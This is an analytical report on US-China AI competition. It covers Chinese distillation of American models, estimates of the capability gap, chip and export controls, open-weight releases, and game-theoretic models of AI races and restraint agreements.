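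Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much computing power a developer saves through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In one example, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, but guesses from several such cases that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability across many subjects with several times less computing power. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, so if distillation saved three-quarters of the computing, the Chinese companies' disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

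Distillation also needs little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on R1's reasoning, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a model generally also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may show how uneven copied skills can be. After its release in July 2026, it ranked third in the world on a general index, but it trailed the best American models in cyberattack tests run by the British and American governments. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, with 41 software flaws to exploit, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing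 on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber skills. That is plausible, because a model that refuses to write attack code gives a model trained on its outputs few examples to learn from. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, but a company distilling the public versions would still have faced them. However, the testers did not check whether distillation caused the weakness, and Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills.

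### The September advisory and China's reply

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and that Moonshot AI alone had drawn on 18 American models.

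The advisory also disputed DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies' judgement that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

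Most of the public numbers on distillation come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, lists the company's counts of suspicious exchanges with Claude: at least 28.8 million by Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts. They are also weak evidence of how much a model improved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model.

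In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. According to the report carried by The Straits Times, the review found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial practice. Alibaba researchers, for example, had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation in a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, although the documents contained no instruction for companies to distil American models.

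The examples in the review differ from the advisory's accusations in that researchers published them openly and many used old teacher models. A February 2026 paper still used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Much Chinese distillation may therefore put familiar skills into models cheap enough for a factory, but do little to match the newest American models. Chinese research also describes distilled models in use, or proposed for use, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

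US officials raised the distillation of American models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Distillation is indeed standard, and American companies and universities also use it. The US objects to its use without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

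### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner likewise told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor. Chan, who testified to a House committee the same month, pointed to Chinese research that American scientists recognise as original. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's answers give a student model a good start in reasoning, but denies that Chinese progress would stop without them.

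Lambert offers other explanations in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, about a model that Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai kept the previous version's base model and gave it much more reinforcement learning. American data companies have also been selling training tasks to Chinese laboratories, perhaps including tasks that American laboratories use. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American company tests a finished model for three months and a Chinese company for a few days, the Chinese company will look almost three months closer than it is.

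CNAS, another Washington think tank, warns that letting distillation continue is dangerous because Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, and AI may soon speed up AI research itself (CNAS, 2026). This is compatible with much of what Toner and Lambert argue. Distillation could be a minor cause of China's past progress and still save its companies several months at a time when months matter a great deal.

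The public evidence can't settle the dispute. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores alone cannot separate the effect of Chinese engineering from that of distillation. A fair test would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, or cutting off access while everything else stayed the same. The claim that distillation is the main cause looks too strong, because it doesn't explain why Chinese companies still pay for large training runs or why their published methods work when others use them.

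### Theft and independent discovery

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival much more than distillation does. The thief gets all the model's abilities without needing the research team or paying for training, and can modify the model freely. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model takes up several terabytes, so stealing it is difficult but possible. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the stolen copy won't improve unless the thief can develop it further.

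A stolen research secret, such as a way to keep a large training run stable, may be only a sentence or two long. Researchers also carry such knowledge to new employers. Toner gives three recent examples of leaks or theft: a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, a former Google employee's conviction for taking information about its AI chips, and a 2026 breach in which hackers took 4 terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time). Stolen chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory to make the chips.

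A rival may also find a method independently, which is easier once it knows that the method works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. The rival still lacks the original data and weights, and has to pay for its own experiments.

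Training time also sets a minimum delay. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version. Meanwhile, the leader keeps improving and can learn from the follower's published work.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Researchers usually calculate the gap by taking a Chinese model and finding how long ago an American model was equally good. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solve which tasks.

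Other estimates rest on less evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek compared its own V4 model with published results. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes a judgement by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a September estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and suggests how far the gap might grow. Some of the figures concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most of the best ones are Chinese.

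| Source and date | What it compares | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data for 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Its V4 and the frontier | Company's own comparison | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | Nine benchmarks, two with unpublished questions | About 8 months |
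| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Sacks, June 2026 | China and the United States | Personal judgement | 6–9 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US model it matched | CAISI's tests in several fields | About 6 months (4 for cyber skills) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | Mozilla's estimate | 3–6 months |
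| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models | Projection from tighter defences and chip rules | Up to 9 months |

The choice of test explains some of the differences. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The science test has become too easy to show much difference between leading models. Developers can also train for a public test, or their training data may contain its answers, so PortBench is probably the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

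Easy tests can also make a percentage gap look small. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent in April, a month before CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind. Both figures can be right, because when models score close to the maximum, several months of progress may add only a point or two.

Release dates also affect the size of the gap. Suppose each new Chinese model matches an American model that is four months old, and a new one appears every three months. The gap then grows from four months to almost seven before each release and drops back afterwards, though neither country has changed its rate of progress. scaling01 adds in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a company that has reached the American level of six months ago will need more than six months to reach today's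 level if it improves more slowly than American companies did.

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. If Lambert is right that American companies hold their models back for longer, the gap between the laboratories is wider than the one between their products. This difference matters more to a government with access to unreleased models than to a company choosing which product to buy.

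### Have tighter defences and chip rules widened the gap?

The gap probably widened between July and November 2026, but it is too early to say how much the new restrictions contributed. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a testing company, within two months of its release, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models.

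*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in August, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime, so the 3-point and 18-point gaps are not comparable. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which used a different benchmark and found that the gap had narrowed from 9 percent in May to 3 percent, the smallest it had recorded.

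Some evidence suggests the restrictions will have an effect. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting Asian data-centre capacity to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its next models because it had fewer advanced chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. Leading models now also show less of their step-by-step reasoning, which leaves less material for training a student model, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this.

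But a model released in November probably did much of its training before these measures took effect. Its developers may also have stored answers from American models. Any large effect should therefore appear in models released in 2027. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether chips or defences caused it, because both changed at about the same time.

### Why governments close off

A state can't recall a dataset or model once a rival has copied it, so governments try to prevent copying. They also restrict access to chips, which are physical goods and can't be downloaded.

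A U.S. Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. It applies, for example, to genetic data on more than 100 people and precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. The executive order behind the rule warned that rivals could use such data to improve their AI. China similarly requires security assessments for exports of "important data."

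Washington has gone furthest in restricting chips, and on November 16, 2026, it announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced ones. Such limits can also increase demand for distillation, the copying that the United States is trying to stop, because a company with few chips has more to gain from training its model on answers already produced with another company's chips.

Access to models is harder to restrict, because companies make money by selling it. The agencies' September advisory recommended that companies give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and never know. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent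 threatened sanctions on Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft. A company could also offer its best model only to a few trusted customers, which would protect its lead but give up most of the income and much of the benefit to its own country.

China has also begun to protect its technology. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that the draft would apply to running a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. Foreigners could therefore still learn from the model's answers. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk adds that exporters of the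 listed technologies must already register in advance.

The exemption fits China's interests. Its companies gain users and outside improvements by publishing their models, and they would lose both under a strict ban. The draft looks like an attempt to keep the option of withholding something important later.

### What openly released models do to a lead

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can use them, so every country starts from at least that level. The release doesn't include the training data or all the know-how, but other developers can adapt the model and distil it freely. China's open releases make the American lead less valuable by offering something almost as good for less money, even though the leading American models are closed. In August, the average test task cost $0.68 with GLM-5.3 and $2.34 with Claude Opus 5.

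Since so many alternatives exist, withholding a model may delay some people much more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with three groups: skilled adversaries such as a hostile state, opportunists such as petty criminals, and the many people who defend software and networks. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

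e^(−λt)

The chance that a group still has no substitute for the model is also the share of the model's usefulness that a release adds for that group. If a rival state needs six months on average to find a substitute, in line with many of the estimates above, its λ is 2, and the chance that it still has none after a year is only 14 percent. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders have a λ of 0.7, so their chance of still having none is 50 percent. By then, withholding the model would be holding back the defenders far more than the rival.

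Whether to publish remains an open question, because opportunists may have no other way to get such a model and nobody can recall published weights. Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders before publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. One safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Skilled users can remove safeguards, but they still deter casual misuse.

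Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and publication with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control gave the best result almost as often as publication with safeguards. Control did better when misuse by opportunists was severe and skilled adversaries were slow to find substitutes. An American model may meet the second condition if no Chinese model can do the same thing, but not if a Chinese company is about to match it.

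Early access helps only if defenders act on it in time. If they put protections in place at an average rate of μ (mu) a year, the chance that they finish before a skilled adversary finds a substitute and before publication is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here T is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline sets the defenders' rate, μ, at 2.5 per year, which means they need about five months on average, and the adversary's rate, λ, at 0.95. With these values, a one-year head start works about 70 percent of the time and a two-week head start only 9 percent. Z.ai chose a staged release for GLM-5.3 because of its cyber capabilities and let selected security companies test it first. By this measure, a head start of a few weeks before publication would protect few of the people who need it.

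The model measures the welfare of a whole society, not which country leads. It also treats access as all or nothing, though a state with few chips can run a large published AI model for only a few users. The United States can therefore benefit from China's open models too, because it has far more computing power to run them.

### Which advantages last longest?

A lead in model quality is the shortest-lived of these advantages. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within a year, even with far less computing power. The lead persists only because American companies keep producing better models before Chinese companies match the existing ones.

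An advantage from exclusive data can last much longer, though how long varies. A rival cannot distil camera footage or combat records from public models that were never trained on them, and rediscovering a training method doesn't supply the data to use it on. But a single theft can end the advantage at once, and combat data loses value as the enemy adapts. If a company sells a model trained on exclusive data, its customers can also extract some of what the model learned from that data.

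Deployed capacity is the hardest to copy. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, mainly because China is short of chips. Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, 25 times as many as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Matching China's output of robots and small drones would take the United States similarly long. Each new factory also needs suppliers and trained workers, which a rival can't get by spying.

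These advantages can also change each other's value. China could put a distilled model into its robots and drones soon after training it, so a short American lead in software may be worth least in the areas where China has the most machines. But the United States can use its data centres to run many more automated AI researchers than China can. If AI starts to speed up its own development substantially, a lead of a few months could grow before Chinese companies can copy it.

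## Does an advantage make a state more or less willing to accept limits?

An advantage in AI usually makes a state demand better terms before it accepts limits, but it does not rule out a deal. Agreement is much harder when both states think they are ahead, or when the weaker state expects the stronger one to break the agreement later. Advantages in data and software make both problems worse because they are hard for outsiders to see and can grow quickly.

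### What each side would accept

Suppose two states are racing to build a powerful AI system (the numbers are invented). Winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth nothing. Racing also carries a 20 percent chance of a shared disaster, which leaves no winner and costs each state 100. If p is a state's chance of winning when there is no disaster, it expects

value of racing = 0.8 × 100p − 0.2 × 100 = 80p − 20

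The states could instead agree to limits, avoid the disaster and divide the 100 between them. A state with a 50 percent chance of winning expects 20 from racing, so it accepts an equal split. A state with a 90 percent chance expects 52, so it refuses an equal split but would accept 60. Its rival, with a 10 percent chance, expects to lose 12 by racing, so it would do much better by accepting the remaining 40.

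As long as the two states agree on the odds, their expected values from racing add up to 40 whoever is ahead, and an agreement gives them 100 to share. An advantage therefore changes how they divide the gain from an agreement, but not its size. A leader that rejects equal limits may still accept limits that favour it. An equal cap can also affect the two states very differently. If both countries were capped at China's current AI computing power, the United States would have to give up most of its data centres and China would give up nothing.

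No deal is possible if each state privately believes it has a 90 percent chance. Each then insists on at least 52, so together they demand at least 104 when there is only 100 to divide. They can't both be right, but neither has a reason to think it is the one that is wrong.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the race is:

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing with a 50% chance of winning | Value of racing with a 90% chance | No deal exists if each state puts its own chance above |
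|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 80.5 | 58% |
| 10% | 35 | 71 | 67% |
| 20% | 20 | 52 | 87.5% |
| 30% | 5 | 33 | Never |

If the chance of disaster is only 5 percent, slight overconfidence on both sides is enough to prevent a deal. If it is above 25 percent, a deal is possible even when each state is certain it would win. A change in how much danger leaders see could therefore matter more than a change in who is ahead. But the table assumes that both states see the same danger. A leader who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will ask for far more than a rival who fears one expects to concede.

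In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that war destroys things both sides value, so rational leaders should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He concluded that they may fail for two main reasons. Either states have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping the terms. Fearon found a third possibility, that the prize cannot be divided, less convincing because states can usually link it to other issues or compensate each other in another way. For example, being first to build a powerful AI system may look indivisible, but states can divide access to the system and the income from it.

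### Secret data and mutual optimism

Two states can both be overconfident even if both reason well. Suppose each has trained a military system on secret data, and each system had an even chance of turning out excellent or ordinary. If only one is excellent, its owner has a 90 percent chance of winning. If the two are equally good, each state has a 50 percent chance. Both states test their own systems and find them excellent, but neither can see the other's results. Each therefore estimates its chance of winning at 70 percent, halfway between 90 and 50, when it is actually 50 percent.

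The states could reach a deal if the chance of disaster were 20 percent, since each would demand 36, but not if it were 5 percent, since each would demand 61.5. Each state could believe it had a 90 percent chance of winning only by overlooking that its rival might have done just as well. Officials can overlook this more easily when they have read their own test results and know almost nothing about the other side's.

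Exclusive data is particularly easy to misjudge. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but not whether an army has labelled its drone footage or left it on old disks. A rival might overestimate the value of the Pentagon's paper-filled archive and underestimate that of a much smaller collection that is ready for training.

The states can't solve the problem just by telling each other what they have. Fearon points out that a state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so its rival has reason to doubt what it claims. Proving a data advantage can also weaken or end it. If China let American officials test a drone detector, they might learn which disguises it misses. If China handed over the training images, it would no longer have exclusive data.

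A state that is unsure of its rival's strength also has to decide how much to offer. A generous offer is more likely to avoid a conflict but leaves less for the state that makes it, which Powell (2006), another political scientist, calls a risk-return trade-off. Suppose the leader in the original example, with its 20 percent chance of disaster, doesn't know whether its rival has a 10 or a 50 percent chance of winning. A rival with a 10 percent chance would agree even if offered nothing, because it expects a loss from racing, while one with a 50 percent chance would want at least 20.

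If the leader offers 20, it keeps 80 for certain. If it offers nothing, it keeps 100 when the rival is weak but ends up in a race worth 20 to it when the rival is strong. Offering nothing is better on average if the leader is more than 75 percent sure that the rival is weak. A rational leader might therefore accept almost a one-in-four chance of a race that both states would rather avoid.

### Why a growing lead makes terms hard to trust

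Good information doesn't help if the stronger state will have a reason to break its promise. Suppose the 100 arrives in ten yearly payments of 10, and two evenly matched states agree to split each payment equally. The agreement limits AI training but lets one state keep collecting data, which will raise its chance of winning a race to 90 percent after a year. That state could then threaten to race unless its rival gave up its share. The rival would probably give in, because it would now expect a loss from racing.

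The rival would have received only 5 by then, but racing today is worth 20 to it, so it races, even though both states would prefer a lasting agreement that gave them 50 each. Offering it the whole first payment of 10 still wouldn't be enough. If the shift in power took five years instead of one, equal shares would give the rival 25 before the terms collapsed, and it would do better to sign.

Fearon argues that growth alone does not explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong. The rising state would like to make a deal to avoid war while it is weak, but it can't make a believable promise about what it will do when it is strong. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the same problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at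 nearly all mental tasks.

Software is hard to limit by agreement because it can change so quickly. A state needs years to build a fleet of warships, and its rival can watch it do so, but a single update can improve a large fleet of drones overnight. An agreement would be easier to trust if it covered everything that was making the lead grow, including data collection and deployment as well as the training of new models. It would also be easier to reach if each state led in something. America leads in data centres and China in factories, so they might be able to exchange concessions, though each would have to accept limits on the advantage it values most.

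### Does a clear lead make the leader more careful?

A state with a secure lead may limit itself without any agreement, because it can slow down and still stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

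A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ (delta) is its lead over the next team. With e at 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1. A team with a large lead can take precautions because its rival would have to run too much risk to overtake it. The same lead allows twice as much safety if enmity is halved, and with more teams the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

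Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the paper's formulas. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to skimping on safety.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
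| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in all three rows, because a team that doesn't know it is behind, or that its rival is close, has no special reason to cut corners. But a state that has tested its own systems can't return to complete ignorance, so the practical choice is usually between private and public knowledge. Which of these is safer depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

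Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are more favourable to openness. In their model, public information makes a race less risky than private information, unless a small difference between the competitors is enough to decide the winner. They note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety, whereas a state that learns it is far behind may drop out. One of their examples is the wartime race for the atomic bomb, in which American scientists feared a German programme that turned out to be far behind their own.

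The lagging state's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids using a risky technology until it catches up. The danger is greater when a laggard is both capable and highly hostile. A leader therefore has reason not to treat every narrowing of the gap as equally alarming.

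*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag, which is how far the follower is behind in time, from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. Most estimates put the lag at three to nine months. Catch-up time is longer than the lag if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did, but it could be almost nothing if the follower stole the leader's model. American leaders who look only at the lag could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long they could safely pause.

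### Are states trapped in a race?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Agreements are very hard to sustain because each side is tempted to cheat even when it trusts the other. Whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the gain from winning compares with the danger of going faster.

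Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, set out a simple test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is their term for AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger. Countries that go at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

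(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, that gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table gives the payoffs for a small and a large shared cost.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
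| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

If the cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If the cost is 40, neither wants to accelerate alone, so restraint is stable once both expect it. But each would still accelerate if it thought the other was going to, because 20 is better than −4. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the main task is to build each country's confidence that the other will hold back.

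In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because income from ordinary AI in the meantime counts for more. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival does. The threat works if enough rounds remain and mutual restraint brings a better income than mutual acceleration. It is useless if the rival can accelerate unnoticed, and it becomes less effective as AGI gets close.

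Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries are identical and fully informed, so their model does not directly cover a leader and a laggard. They leave unequal payoffs and private information for later work. A small change to the example suggests what might happen when one country is ahead. If c stays at 10 and the leader has a 90 percent chance of being first at the baseline pace, it would gain at most 8 by accelerating, which is less than the cost of 10. If the laggard could raise its chance from 10 to 30 percent by accelerating, it would gain 16.

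The laggard would therefore abandon the restraint. The leader would then face the added danger anyway and would have strong reason to accelerate too. In this example, a large advantage makes the leader more willing to accept a slower pace and the laggard less willing. A leader that wanted the slower pace to last would have to give its rival something in return.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. They accept two assumptions that advocates of a race make: the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival might attack before the project was finished. The developer might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. Even if the developer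 kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. It should therefore hold back if q is more than one in nine. On these numbers, even fairly weak evidence that the rival is keeping its promise to hold back would be enough.

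This result depends heavily on the payoffs chosen, however. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50 percent confident. A leading state that expected to win safely might also value racing alone more than mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of a state that would race. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. Going ahead is the smaller risk for a state that puts its own survival first.

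Their argument is also limited to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because civilian and military systems look much alike and will be in use everywhere. They think superintelligence is a better candidate because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would stand out from ordinary AI work. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect limits on surveillance data or drone software. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop work on superintelligence, not on AI in general.

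*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which two companies can change speed at any time and their AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of a steadily improving standard of safety. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels, both racing and "pacing" (slowing down to let safety catch up) can be stable, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China.

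Suppose joint progress at full speed raises each company's profits by 10 percent a year, and safety can improve only half as fast as AI. Slowing AI to match would then cost each company about 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. Two equal companies would be better off slowing down if a race carried more than about a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster. Each might still want to get ahead of the other, so the risk may have to be higher before both keep to the slower pace.

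In the pacing strategy, when one company is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safety standard, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It can pause because the rival must close the gap before overtaking it.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If nobody sees a company's new abilities until they are deployed, the company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A longer delay before deployment makes cheating more attractive, so unreleased models are a problem for any agreement that depends on mutual trust. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, openness could increase the danger. The conclusions probably differ mainly because the teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can't watch each other over time and respond to cheating.

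### Could sharing data or models buy restraint?

A leader could offer to share technology with a rival that stays out of the most dangerous part of a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain does not require either side to be able to monitor the other perfectly.

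They find that sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stay out of a race when promised payments would not. Suppose the United States promised to pay China every year not to race. After a few years, China might be too far behind to start racing again, and the United States could stop paying. China would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

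When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is very far behind, the leader can ignore its threat to race, because racing would leave the laggard worse off on average. In the first example in this section, this is true of any state with less than a 25 percent chance of winning. If the two are almost level, the laggard has a good chance of winning, and a few shared discoveries might put it in front. A lead of several months might fall between these extremes, but the model does not give the workable range in months.

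The closest historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the early 1960s. It is hard to know how much sharing the technology contributed to this, since many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that critics blame the sharing of civilian technology for leading some states to develop weapons they otherwise would not have.

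The parallel with the United States and China is also imperfect because the treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. It mostly restrained weaker states, with the approval of stronger ones. Trager observes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful. Earlier, in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan's strict monitoring and penalties. The leader's willingness to discuss limits was not enough, because the laggard had to trust the terms while it was in a weaker position.

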